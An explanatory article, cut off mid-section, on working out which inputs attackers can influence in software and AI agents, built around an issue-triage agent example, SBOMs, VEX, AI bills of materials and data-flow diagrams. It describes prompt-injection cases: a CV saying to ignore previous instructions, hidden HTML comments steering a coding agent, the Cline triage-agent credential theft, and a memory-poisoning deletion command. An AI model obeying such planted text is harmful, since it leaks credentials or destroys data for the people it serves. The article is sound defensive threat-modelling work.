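# Identifying which inputs an attacker can influence in software and AI agents

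## What it means for an attacker to influence an input

Software acts on content that other people produce, such as forms, files, messages from other services and web pages. Some of those people may want the software to misbehave. Identifying attacker-influenceable inputs means working out which of a particular system's inputs such a person could have written or changed. Engineers need to know this before they can decide what to check, filter or distrust. The task is as old as networked software, but it has grown since about 2023, as developers connected language models to search engines, mailboxes and code repositories, so that ordinary English in a web page or bug report can now change what a program does.

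Teams usually keep records such as a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, and a data-flow diagram, which shows how data moves between its parts, but neither has to state who can write that data. Finding out takes separate analysis, which relies on a few terms.

### The basic terms

An input is content that reaches a system and can affect what it does, such as the title of a bug report. An entry point is a place where data from outside comes in. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, gives the example of a college library's website in its archived guide *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*. The login page, which anybody can open, is one entry point, and the search page, which only logged-in users and librarians can use, is another. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* also counts network connections, files and the registry (the settings database in Windows)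 as entry points.

A trust boundary is a line in a model of the system where the level of trust or privilege changes. On the library site, one runs between a visitor's browser and the web server.

Inputs and entry points are easy to confuse. When a student searches the library catalogue, the site's own database returns records that librarians typed in weeks earlier. A list of the pages a student can open would not show that librarians wrote their contents.

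Two more terms, source and sink, come from the study of program code. A source is a point where untrusted data enters, and a sink is an operation that becomes dangerous if untrusted data reaches it. *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2* (Lobacevski, 2021) describes a small program that a colleague wrote for a hacking contest on GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. Users there report bugs and request features by opening "issues". The program pasted the body of each new issue into a system command. The issue body was the source and the call that ran the command was the sink, so contestants could run their own commands by opening an issue. Lobacevski then found similar flaws in published tools.

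Outsiders control only some of the data that accompanies an issue or a proposed change. They control titles, bodies and comments, as well as fields that few people would suspect, such as email addresses and the names of code branches. A branch name can carry a working command even though it cannot contain spaces. Lobacevski considers outsiders unlikely to control the name of the main repository or the number of a proposed change.

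Finally, an attacker model states who the attacker is and what they can already read, write or do. A short example is "Anyone with a free account, who can open issues but cannot change code". The draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards body, emphasizes the goals and motives of a "threat actor". Motives help in ranking threats, but access matters more for deciding which inputs an attacker could influence. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which covers the company's system for running AI agents on repositories, gives a fuller attacker model. In this model, the attacker can take over untrusted components, such as the containers that isolate programs from one another, and make them behave arbitrarily within their privileges. The attacker is assumed to be unable to compromise the hardware or the cryptography, and side channels, such as leaks through timing, are out of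 scope.

### Four kinds of influence

Writing is the plainest kind of influence. An outsider who opens an issue chooses every word of it.

An attacker can also alter part of something that other people wrote. GitHub's *Script injections* describes an automated check that copies the title of a proposed change into a short shell script and runs it. The project's maintainers wrote all of the script except the title. If the title contains a quotation mark, it can close the quoted text early and make the shell execute whatever follows, so an attacker who controls only the title can control what the script does.

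An attacker can also change part of an input that a trusted person submits. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) discusses an exploit in which a website secretly adds text to a passage that a visitor copies. When the visitor pastes the passage into a chatbot, the attacker's words appear to be part of the visitor's own question.

Selecting means affecting which content a system reads. Greshake and colleagues point out that attackers could use search-engine optimisation to push a poisoned page up the results, so that a model with web search is more likely to retrieve it. An attacker can also influence the input without writing or editing a page, for example by promoting an old one that was written in good faith but whose instructions no longer apply.

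Withholding is the easiest kind of influence to miss, because it leaves no suspicious text to find. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that decides which items an agent may read, based on who wrote or endorsed them. Maintainers can configure it so that a thumbs-down from one of them hides a comment from the agent, even if another maintainer gave it a thumbs-up. GitHub Next concedes that the filter would still trust a maintainer whose account an attacker had taken over. One stolen account could therefore be enough to hide a colleague's warning.

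Outsiders can sometimes withhold content too. *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan's account of flaws in the build system of the coding tool Cline, explains how an attacker with a foothold in that system could fill a shared store of build files with junk until GitHub's clean-up rule deleted the genuine files. With those gone, the attacker could put forged files in their place.

### How an agent assembles its context

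A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reads content and calls tools to act. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the loop into steps:

1. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a prompt from its user.
2. Some agents then fetch relevant documents from a database.
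3. The model may write out some reasoning about what to do next.
4. It generates a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the values to pass to it.
5. The surrounding software runs the tool.
6. The result goes back to the agent, and the loop returns to step 2.

A model's context is everything it receives before it produces its next output. A conventional program can keep its inputs apart, for example by storing a configuration file in one variable and a visitor's comment in another. Wang and colleagues stress that an agent holds all its inputs in a single context, with only textual separators between them. The model processes the context as one sequence, so text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one.

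In indirect prompt injection, someone other than an agent's user or operator places instructions in content that the agent reads. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The candidate has added a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit. Both the employer's request and the candidate's CV reach the model as text, so the model may follow the candidate's instructions instead of the employer's.

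Greshake and colleagues introduced the concept in 2023 with attacks on Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker would type into the model directly, but these attacks showed that text on a web page could steer the model even when the person viewing the page could not see it. The same technique has since worked on code repositories. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes an attack on GitHub's Copilot agent that began with an HTML comment in an issue. GitHub hides such comments from people reading the issue, but the agent received the full text.

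Developers now train most models to ignore malicious instructions, as GitHub Next notes, though attackers keep rephrasing them. When adnanthekhan tested a planted instruction on a copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, followed it in every attempt. This was one researcher's test of one configuration, so it is weak evidence of how often newer models would comply. The success rate matters less for identification than it may seem, because an attacker has influenced the input even when the model ignores the instruction.

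### The issue-triage agent

One example will run through everything that follows. A company keeps its code in a public repository, where anyone with an account can open an issue. So many arrive that the maintainers set up an agent to sort them. GitHub's *IssueOps* documents a modest version of such an agent, which starts when somebody opens an issue, reads the title and description, and replies with at most two comments. The agent in this example does rather more. It reads:

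- the text of the issue, including its title and comments;
- an instruction file, kept by the maintainers in the repository, which tells it how to label and answer issues;
- notes that it saved in earlier runs, such as "crashes on start-up usually come from the old installer";
- the description of a tool that looks up error codes, written by the outside supplier who provides the tool.

A tool description is a short text that tells the model what a tool does and how to call it, so it is also part of the context. The agent can post comments, save new notes and propose changes to the code.

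Suppose a stranger reports a crash. The surrounding software puts the instruction file, the saved notes, the tool description and the new issue into the context. The model calls the supplier's tool to look up the error code, and the software adds the result to the context. The model then drafts a reply, saves a note about the crash and perhaps proposes a fix. At least three parties (the stranger, the maintainers and the supplier) contributed text that the model read before it acted, and the notes may contain traces of what many earlier strangers wrote.

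According to adnanthekhan, Cline's maintainers ran an agent of this kind from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it, and an attacker could have used it to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February somebody used one of those credentials to publish an unauthorised version. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* cautiously attributes the theft to the triage agent. adnanthekhan calls that the most obvious route but leaves open whether the thief took it. Levi's *GitLost* describes a proof of concept from Noma Security, a company that sells protection for agents, in which a crafted issue in a public repository led one of GitHub's workflow agents to disclose data from the same organisation's private repositories.

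When an ordinary script passes the same issue text to a command line, the same strangers can write that text, but it does harm only if the shell interprets it as code. A programmer can search for the line where that could happen. Lobacevski's repair puts the issue title into an environment variable, a named value that the shell treats as data, and has the script print that value. Attackers can still influence the title just as much, but it can no longer run as a command.

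Nothing that simple works for the agent, because its job is to read the text and act on what it means. The maintainers also can't shut strangers out altogether, because triage agents need to read what the community writes, as GitHub Next observes. Unlike the script, whose inputs are fixed in its code, an agent can choose what to read next. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists untrusted inputs and decisions made at runtime among the reasons agents need different safeguards from ordinary automation. A stranger's issue could send the triage agent to a file or comment thread that nobody expected it to open.

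### Four attackers, four lists

We can't say which of this agent's inputs an attacker can influence without specifying the attacker. The table compares four possible attackers. For this comparison only, suppose that the company lets paying customers mark their issues as urgent and that the agent reads urgent issues first.

| Input | Outsider | Paying customer | Tool supplier | Employee who can change the repository |
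|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | Writes issues and comments | Writes them, and moves its own to the front | Writes them, like any outsider | Writes them, and deletes other people's |
| Instruction file | No influence | No influence | No influence | Writes it |
| Saved notes | Only through what the agent copies from issues | Only through what the agent copies from issues | Through issues and through the tool's results | Edits them directly, if they sit in the repository |
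| Tool description | No influence | No influence | Writes it | Removes the tool or substitutes another |

Each column gives the answer for one attacker. The customer and the outsider can write the same things but differ in selection. Because the repository is public, the supplier can do whatever an outsider can, and it also controls the tool description. The row for saved notes is the least certain because it depends on what the agent chooses to keep. Filling it in properly requires finding the notes' influence set, which is every party that could affect them directly or through other content.

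Published attacker models differ in the same way. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes outsiders, people who control content that the agent may consume, supply-chain attackers, insiders, and compromised outside services. The supplier in the table comes closest to the supply-chain attacker, which the survey illustrates with a malicious calculator plugin. GitHub's *Security Architecture* treats the configuration that sets up each workflow as trusted. That is reasonable against outsiders and untrusted tool servers, but would be a mistake against an employee who can edit the configuration.

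Researchers disagree about whether to trust the user. Wang and colleagues class the user's prompt as generally trusted, while Dehghantanha says a system must handle user inputs defensively. Both can be right, depending on who the user is. A programmer who runs an agent on her own laptop has little reason to attack it, whereas a company that offers an agent to the public has to expect that some users will. For the triage agent, it is unclear who the user is, since the maintainers wrote the request but a stranger triggers each run. Cline's workflow copied the issue title into the prompt, so a stranger's words ended up in the part of the context that Wang and colleagues would call trusted.

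## What component inventories record and omit

A company that wants to make a table of attackers and inputs for its systems will probably start with records it already has. One of the most likely is a software bill of materials (SBOM).

### What an SBOM entry contains

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the official list of what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain. The updated list, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, its date and the tool that generated it. The other eight describe each component.

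Suppose that the supplier of the triage agent's error-code tool wrote it in Java and used Log4j, a popular library for writing log messages. The tool's SBOM would contain an entry like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Component name | log4j-core |
| Component version | 2.14.1 |
| Component producer | Apache Software Foundation |
| Component identifier | pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1 |
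| Component hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Component hash value | (64 hexadecimal digits) |
| Component license | Apache-2.0 |
| Component dependency relationship | Included in error-lookup 3.2 |

The hash is a fingerprint of the file that lets a customer check that its copy matches the entry. The identifier lets a scanner look up the component in databases of known vulnerabilities. The dependency field links the entry to the rest of the inventory, which should also include the libraries that other libraries depend on.

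None of these fields describes the data that Log4j handles when the tool runs. The producer field names a party with influence, since whoever publishes Log4j can change what it does, but no field records who writes the text that Log4j logs. CISA also lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, although they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. The triage agent's instruction file might therefore be missing from the company's SBOM. A stranger's issue would certainly be missing, because it isn't a component.

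### The Log4j flaw

In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j disclosed a serious flaw in how the library handled log messages. The flaw affected version 2.14.1, the one in the sample entry. If a message contained a certain kind of lookup expression, the library would contact the server named in the expression and could download and run code from it. An attacker only had to get such an expression logged, for example by typing it into a search box whose contents the program recorded.

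An inventory helps a company find out which of its programs contain Log4j, the library with the flaw. If a program's complete SBOM doesn't list Log4j, the company can move on to the next program. If it does, the company still doesn't know whether anyone can exploit the flaw there, because that depends on whether text from outsiders reaches the logger.

The SBOM entry would be the same whether the error-code tool logs only "service started" and "service stopped" or logs every code it looks up. No stranger can put an expression into the log in the first case. In the second, a stranger can open an issue with an expression where the error code should be, and the triage agent may copy it into the tool call.

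### Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange

A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a security advisory in which the supplier, or anyone else, fills this gap by asserting whether a particular vulnerability affects a particular product. The status can be affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) defines five machine-readable justifications that an author can attach to "not affected".

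| Justification | What the author asserts | An example from CISA |
|---|---|---|
| component_not_present | The product does not include the component | Developers removed an unneeded program from a container image before deployment |
| vulnerable_code_not_present | The component is there, but the flawed code is not | The compiler stripped out the flawed function |
| vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path | The flawed code is there but can never run | An application used the OpenSSL library only for random numbers, so it never ran the code with the Heartbleed flaw |
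| vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary | The flawed code may run, but an attacker cannot use it | Only a hardware malfunction or the installation process calls the logger |
| inline_mitigations_already_exist | An attacker may influence the flawed code, but a built-in protection stops the attack | The program cleans the input before the flawed code receives it |

The claim that an adversary cannot control the vulnerable code bears most directly on attacker influence. CISA permits this claim when an attacker could not exploit the flaw "without exploiting at least one other vulnerability". In the logger example, the flawed code is present and runs, but a broken part triggers it rather than a person. In another example, the programmer hard-coded a value, so the vulnerable function never receives what users type. A product can also contain EternalBlue, a flaw in Windows file sharing,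 and still be safe if its file-sharing ports are off and users cannot access the operating system to turn them on.

With inline mitigations, the attacker can influence how the vulnerable code runs, but another control blocks the attack. CISA's example is again EternalBlue, but this time the port is open and the device's built-in firewall, which the user cannot reconfigure, blocks access to it.

The two justifications lead to the same status but affect a list of attacker-influenceable inputs differently. The first removes the input from the list, while the second keeps it there and records a defence, so the flaw could become exploitable if a later release dropped that defence. The distinction is not always clear. CISA's examples of inline mitigations include a multiplication that cannot overflow because one of the two numbers is always 1, which an analyst could arguably describe as code the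 attacker cannot control.

Definitions also differ between formats. SPDX, one of the two most widely used SBOM formats, defines the no-control justification in *VexJustificationType* as applying where an attacker "cannot mount any anticipated attack", so the claim covers only attacks its author thought of. CISA's wording is stricter, though it too leaves out attacks that combine several vulnerabilities.

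According to CISA, both the no-control claim and the inline-mitigation claim depend on "an expert analysis of the structure of the code". VEX therefore lets a supplier record whether an attacker can control the vulnerable code, but doesn't provide a way to determine it. A VEX document also isn't required to include an attacker model. The supplier of the error-code tool doesn't know that one customer has connected the tool to an agent that reads strangers' issues. The supplier might assume that only its customers' own programmers submit error codes, and declare in good faith that no adversary can control the logger.

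Readers have little means of checking a "not affected" entry. One practitioner interviewed for *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023) said that it is very hard to prove a negative, and that the only way to refute such an entry is to build a working exploit. Another, who had once worked on the attacking side, said that attackers can take their time and combine weaknesses that each look harmless. These are a few people's opinions, but CISA's exclusion of chained attacks makes the second hard to dismiss.

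SBOMs also seem to rarely include VEX data. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) notes that few tools automatically process VEX data in CycloneDX, the other main SBOM format. The study found no real-world SBOM with embedded VEX data, although large companies such as Cisco publish VEX documents.

Researchers have begun to test whether language-model agents could do the assessment. *VEX-Bench* (2026) has them judge whether a known flaw in a dependency affects the project that uses it, and choose among four reasons adapted from CISA's list. For one of these reasons, the agent must check every dependency list, every file that fixes exact versions, and any source code that the project has copied in or generated. Even this check would not show who can write the project's inputs.

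### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis automates part of the expert's work by checking whether a program could ever run the vulnerable code. The tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call one another, and follows the calls from the program's entry points.

*CAPE* (2026) describes one such procedure, which its authors applied to OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents:

1. Remove the links that record only that a package contains a function. If they stayed, the search could "reach" every function in a package just by reaching the package.
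2. Remove test files, because tests import nearly everything.
3. Starting from all the entry points at once, visit everything one call away, then everything two calls away, and so on.
4. If the search never arrives at the vulnerable component, treat the alert as a false positive.

Automated analysis can cut the number of alerts considerably. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), it confirmed 31 of the 121 vulnerabilities that scanners had reported in 12 popular projects written in Go, a reduction of 74.4%. For the monitoring system Prometheus, the reduction was 90%.

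Twelve projects make a small sample, and Go is a favourable case because its vulnerability database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form. Most advisories elsewhere don't, so people have to check them by hand. *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* (2019) relays a similar, older claim by commercial vendors that application code never refers to 70–80% of its dependencies. However, the vendors sell the tools that find these dependencies, and the figure counts libraries rather than alerts.

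The remaining alerts still don't show whether an attacker controls the input. A path through the call graph means that a function can run, but the graph doesn't show whose data the function will receive. Both versions of the error-code tool call the logger, so reachability analysis would keep the Log4j alert for both, even though a stranger can choose the logged text in only one. To tell them apart, an analyst also has to follow the data, as taint analysis does.

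Radanliev (2026), in *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, adds a further test by counting a flaw as exploitable only if the component is present, becomes active when the system runs, and could be exploited under the policies the system enforces. This should remove more false alarms, but an analyst still needs to know what an attacker can do under those policies. For example, if a policy lets the public open issues, a stranger can submit text without violating that policy.

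Reachability analysis can also wrongly treat a flaw as unreachable. CISA warns analysts not to assume a single path of execution, because an attacker may be able to divert execution. The result also depends on which starting points the analyst chooses. If the analyst had forgotten that the agent can call the error-code tool, the search might never have reached the code that logs error codes.

### Bills of materials for AI

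These methods all start from a known flaw in a listed component. The triage agent can go wrong without such a flaw, because a stranger's instructions may steer it even when every library is up to date. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the inventory to models, datasets and other parts that an ordinary SBOM can miss.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, published its minimum elements for such a document in May. There are about fifty, in seven groups. For the triage agent, the maintainers would record:

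- the model's name, version and producer, and a hash of its weights (the numbers that the model learned in training);
- the origin of its training datasets, including who contributed to them and how they were collected;
- the tools that the agent uses, including the error-code tool;
- its security controls, which can include protections against prompt injection.

One element, "system data flow", comes closer to showing what an attacker can influence. It describes how data moves between components, including connections to outside services and web search. The maintainers could use it to record that issues pass from GitHub to the model, but the guidance has no element for who can write those issues. It also has no element for prompts, so the instruction file would have to go under a broader one.

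The dataset entries are more informative. If they show that a developer collected a dataset by crawling the web, a reader can infer that anyone with a website might have contributed. But the security company Trail of Bits pointed out in *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* that AIBOMs would not capture whether attackers had controlled the order in which a model took in its training data. Reordering can poison a model even when every item in the dataset is genuine. It is a form of selection, and a list of contents has no natural place to record it.

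*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The team designed an AIBOM with ten categories, tried it on the laboratory's own AI platform and filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many entries depended on statements by the models' publishers that nobody could verify, and filling in the forms by hand took too much work to do at scale. The team concluded that a bill of materials can list an AI system's components but not how they combine to create exploitable vulnerabilities. It then turned to automated tests that check model files for problems such as tampering and hidden malicious code. Those tests don't yet cover the connectors and tools through which an agent receives content.

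Signatures address part of the verification problem. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) proposes that developers sign each dataset, piece of code and set of model weights so that later tampering is visible. It cautions that "trusted" in this scheme does not necessarily mean "secure". If the triage agent's software automatically signed every saved note, a valid signature would show that nobody had changed the note afterwards. The note could still contain instructions that the agent had copied from a stranger's issue.

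### Agent-BOM

In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to build a record that covers an agent's behaviour as well as its parts. They start from six questions an auditor would ask after an incident: where the risk entered the system, how it developed, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, what triggered the harmful action and what damage resulted.

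They then rate ten kinds of record on each question. SBOMs and AIBOMs both get partial credit for finding where a risk entered, which means the auditor would have to infer a good deal or piece together several sources. Neither gets credit on the other five questions.

The authors assigned these ratings themselves, and the only record with full marks on every question is Agent-BOM, which they designed around those same questions. All nine alternatives, from lists of libraries to detailed traces of an agent's run, get the same partial mark on where the risk entered, so the rating is too coarse to show much about inventories in particular. A partial mark still seems about right for SBOMs, because the producer field records one party with influence and omits the rest.

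Agent-BOM represents the agent as a graph. Some nodes are lasting parts, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and others are things that occur during a run, including outside content, goals, reasoning and actions. Links can record, for example, that an action wrote something to memory and that a later run read it back. Nodes also have attributes such as source, trust level and integrity status. An auditor starts from a suspicious node, traces backwards to its origin and forwards to its effects, and checks whether the path meets the conditions for a particular type of attack.

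The researchers tried this on OpenClaw. In one scenario, the attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule to its memory, then retrieved and ran the command in a later session. The graph traced the deletion to the saved memory and then to the outside content where the command originated, which an SBOM could not have done. But the evaluation consisted of four staged scenarios, so the researchers knew the origin of each attack before they looked for it.

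Somebody also has to fill in the graph's attributes correctly. A goal counts as hijacked only if, among other conditions, the backward trace leads to an untrusted outside input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent, so someone must already have decided which inputs to distrust. For example, if the recording software lists the triage agent as the source of the note "crashes on start-up usually come from the old installer" and marks it as trusted, an audit could stop there and find nothing wrong. If the software traces the note back to an issue, the auditor still has to know from the repository's settings that anyone with an account can open one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate attributes or missing records can produce incomplete paths and ambiguous verdicts.

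### The case for inventories

CISA presents SBOMs as a necessary step that will not resolve every security concern. Their main benefit is that an organisation can check for a newly discovered flaw much faster with them than without. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice of the G7 guidance from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, makes the same case for AI systems. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and should be connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

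Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that AIBOMs would also give vendors a reason to use better-sourced models and data, since customers could see what they were buying. But they criticize the G7 list because it is not mandatory and because they consider elements such as "security controls" too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They propose starting from a smaller common core that includes the data an AI system retrieves while it works and the software that connects it to tools. The inventory would then cover more of what the triage agent reads, but it still wouldn't record who can write that content.

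An inventory is most useful at the start of a search for inputs an attacker can influence, because it lists outside parties that the maintainers might otherwise leave out of an attacker model. The company's own inventory would show that a supplier provides the error-code tool, and the supplier's SBOM would add the publishers of Log4j.

Under CISA's rules for SBOMs, an author who cannot fill in a field should state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld. Maintainers could do the same when they list who can write to each input. Readers could easily take a blank next to the saved notes to mean "nobody", whereas "unknown" would show them that someone still has to find out.

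## What data-flow diagrams, lineage records and logs omit

An inventory lists a system's parts but not how content moves between them. Engineers usually draw that movement as a data-flow diagram (DFD). Some systems also keep lineage records, which trace a piece of data back to its origin, and logs of what happened in each run.

### A diagram of the triage agent

*Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) lists four kinds of element in a data-flow diagram (DFD). Processes are running code. Data stores, such as files and databases, hold data. External entities are people, or code outside the owners' control, that send data to the system or receive data from it. Data flows are the arrows that connect the other elements. For security work, analysts add trust boundaries, usually as dotted lines.

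A diagram of the issue-triage agent might have these flows:

| Data | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | Issue author (external entity) | Issue tracker (process) |
| Issue text | Issue tracker | Triage agent (process) |
| Instruction file | Repository (data store) | Triage agent |
| Saved notes | Notes file (data store) | Triage agent |
| New notes | Triage agent | Notes file |
| Error code | Triage agent | Error-code tool (external entity) |
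| Tool description and results | Error-code tool | Triage agent |
| Comments and proposed changes | Triage agent | Issue tracker |

Unlike an inventory, this shows that notes flow from the agent into a file and back, so text from one issue can affect how the agent handles a later one.

The rules for drawing data-flow diagrams also exclude some flows. *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) explains that every flow must start or end at a process. An arrow can't run directly from an external entity to a data store or to another external entity, because that flow would belong in the external entity's own diagram. So if an employee opens the notes file in a text editor and changes a line, the diagram has no arrow for the change unless somebody adds the editor as a process. And if the maintainers drew GitHub's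 issue tracker as an external entity, which would be reasonable because they don't control its code, the diagram would omit the issue author.

### Two deployments with the same diagram

Suppose the company runs the triage agent on two repositories. One is public, and anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue there. The other is a private repository for an internal product, open to twelve employees. Both deployments use the same model, libraries, instruction file and error-code tool, so their inventories are identical. Their data-flow diagrams are also identical, because in each deployment an issue author sends text to the issue tracker, which passes it to the agent.

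An attacker whose only access is a free GitHub account can write issue text in the public repository but not in the private one, assuming the twelve employees write their own issues and don't paste in emails from customers.

The inventory and the data-flow diagram are the same for both deployments, so any procedure that uses only these documents must give the same answer for both when asked whether the outsider can write the issue text. A yes or no will be wrong for one of them, because the outsider can write the text in the public repository but not in the private one. The only way to avoid a mistake is to answer "unknown", and then someone has to check the repositories' settings.

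A cautious analyst could distrust everything from an external entity. This would add some unnecessary precautions to the private deployment, which may be acceptable. But the same caution would require distrusting data stores too, because the diagram doesn't show who can edit them. The instruction file comes from the repository, which is inside the system, and the diagram looks the same whether two maintainers or every contractor can edit that file. If the analyst distrusted both external entities and data stores, the agent would have no trusted instructions, and the analysis would no longer separate one input from another.

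As before, the answer also depends on the attacker: one of the twelve employees could write the issue text in both repositories.

### Labelling the writers

An analyst could tell the two deployments apart if their data-flow diagrams labeled the issue author "anyone with a GitHub account" in one and "twelve employees" in the other.

Adding the label is good practice, but it records a fact about access that somebody had to look up in the repository's settings. Nobody could have worked it out from the components and flows. A reader still needs an attacker model to know whether the attacker might be one of the twelve.

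Tools that analyse DFDs depend on such added facts. Abi-Antoun and colleagues built one that gives every element a trust level and an owner, and each data store and data flow a "write protection" property. Many of these properties start as "Unknown", and the tool prompts the user for a value when a missing one prevents a check. It applies rules based on STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. For example, an element that anybody could own must have a trust level of "None". Another rule flags data as possibly tainted if it flows from a less trusted source to a more trusted destination.

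*xDECAF* (2026) describes a newer framework that lets users define their own labels, rules for how labels spread along flows, and constraints that flows must satisfy. The maintainers could label issue text "outsider", specify that a process passes on the labels of whatever it reads, and forbid "outsider" data from reaching the notes file. The software could then find every path that breaks the rule. The maintainers would still have to decide where to put the label, because the software would only work out its consequences.

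Labels can also go out of date. If the company made its private repository public, every component and flow would stay the same, but the label "twelve employees" would immediately be wrong.

### What else diagrams leave out

Who can write the data is one of several things missing from DFDs. In a position paper, Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, use a hospital's information system to illustrate four shortcomings:

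- **Security concepts.** The notation has no precise way to record protections, assumptions about the attacker, or which parties trust each other.
- **The data itself.** A flow has only a label, so two differently labelled flows might carry the same data. The notation also doesn't separate data that a program treats as data from data that it treats as code.
- **Levels of abstraction.** An analyst can break a process into smaller processes, but can't show that the system relies on a lower layer for its security. The hospital's records are safe in transit because of TLS, an encryption protocol that its own application doesn't implement.
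- **Deployment.** The diagram doesn't show which machines the processes run on, so it gives little help in deciding where to control access.

Data-flow diagrams don't distinguish data from code. This matters a great deal for the triage agent, because an arrow marked "issue text" looks the same whether it leads to a program that stores the text or to a model that may follow instructions in it.

Sion and colleagues found that analysts use trust boundaries with three conflicting meanings, so a boundary alone doesn't reliably supply the missing information about attackers. A boundary can separate different levels of trust or privilege. It can express an assumption about the attacker, such as that outsiders cannot reach anything inside it. Or it can describe deployment, such as which machines share a local network.

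The lines in the hospital diagram have different meanings. The outer lines, around the hospital and the cloud service, show where components are deployed, while the line around the cloud storage marks a different level of privilege. The line around the cloud service could also mean that the attacker is outside it, but an attacker may already be inside the hospital. A reader who assumes that every line keeps attackers out could therefore overlook that attacker.

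The triage agent's diagram has the same ambiguity. A line between the issue author and the issue tracker is correct in both deployments if it means that they are on different machines, but to show where an attacker could be, it needs a note listing who can reach the tracker.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* objects to the question in the paper's subtitle, "Are Data Flow Diagrams Enough?", because no single definition of "enough" suits everyone. It also proposes a fourth meaning of "trust boundary", in which some control separates principals (parties with their own identities and permissions). This meaning is the most useful for finding inputs an attacker can influence, because an analyst can inspect the control. For issue text, the control is the repository's permission check, and the analyst still has to find out whom it lets through.

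Sion and colleagues warn that when the notation has no place for an assumption, people at best write it down separately and at worst keep it in their heads and may forget it. They want a dedicated modelling language for this information, but concede that a richer language would be harder to adopt. Much of the appeal of data-flow diagrams is that a mixed group can draw one in a workshop without much training.

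### Comparing the drawing with the program

So far the diagram has been incomplete but accurate. In practice it may also be wrong, because its author drew how they thought the system worked. Abi-Antoun and colleagues report that developers at Microsoft quite often produced a DFD during the security review itself. One large project there had more than 1,400 completed diagrams, far too many to check by hand, so the researchers developed a partly automatic method:

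1. A tool examines the compiled program and extracts which functions call which others.
2. Matching rules turn these calls into DFD elements. For example, a call to any function in a certain Windows library whose name begins with "Reg" produces a data store called "Registry".
3. The tool compares the resulting "as-built" diagram with the one that people drew. It marks what appears in both, what appears only in the program and what appears only in the drawing.
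4. The developers correct the drawing, adjust the rules or record why a difference is harmless.

A tool that compares data-flow diagrams with the programs they describe was tested on Minesweeper, the small game that came with Windows. The diagram showed a user, the game, two files and a graphics library. It left out two entry points: the Windows Registry and Game Explorer, which enforces parental controls. Someone using the diagram as a list of inputs would not have asked who could write the game's Registry entries. The tool also marked the user as missing from the program, presumably because it looks for calls between pieces of software.

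Larger systems needed more work. For one part of an unreleased operating system, an early comparison found 11 matches, 44 connections that were only in the program and 30 that were only in the diagram. Most of the mismatches came from grouping the functions without the developers' help. After an hour's meeting and a few emails, the team had accounted for all of them. One discrepancy was a process that saved its settings by launching another program, which wrote them to the Registry. The threat model should have mentioned this, although it wasn't a security flaw.

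In another case, the threat model for a program that looks up internet addresses referred to files that no longer existed. The tool produced a rough replacement diagram within minutes. The researchers followed an unexpected arrow in the diagram to a call that the official documentation discouraged because of security loopholes.

These are only a few cases, but they show that a diagram can omit entire entry points even for a very simple program. The method would help less with an agent that decides at runtime what to read. In the operating-system case, the tool could detect that one program launched another but not which arguments the first program passed. For the triage agent, a similar tool would identify the code that opens files but not which files the agent will open.

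A perfect as-built diagram still couldn't distinguish the public repository from the private one, because the same program produces the same diagram in both.

### Evidence that diagrams help

DFDs can still be useful. Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, ran an experiment with 24 master's students in Hamburg. Each student analysed two similar Java applications, a week apart. They had the source code and a short description for both applications, and a DFD for only one.

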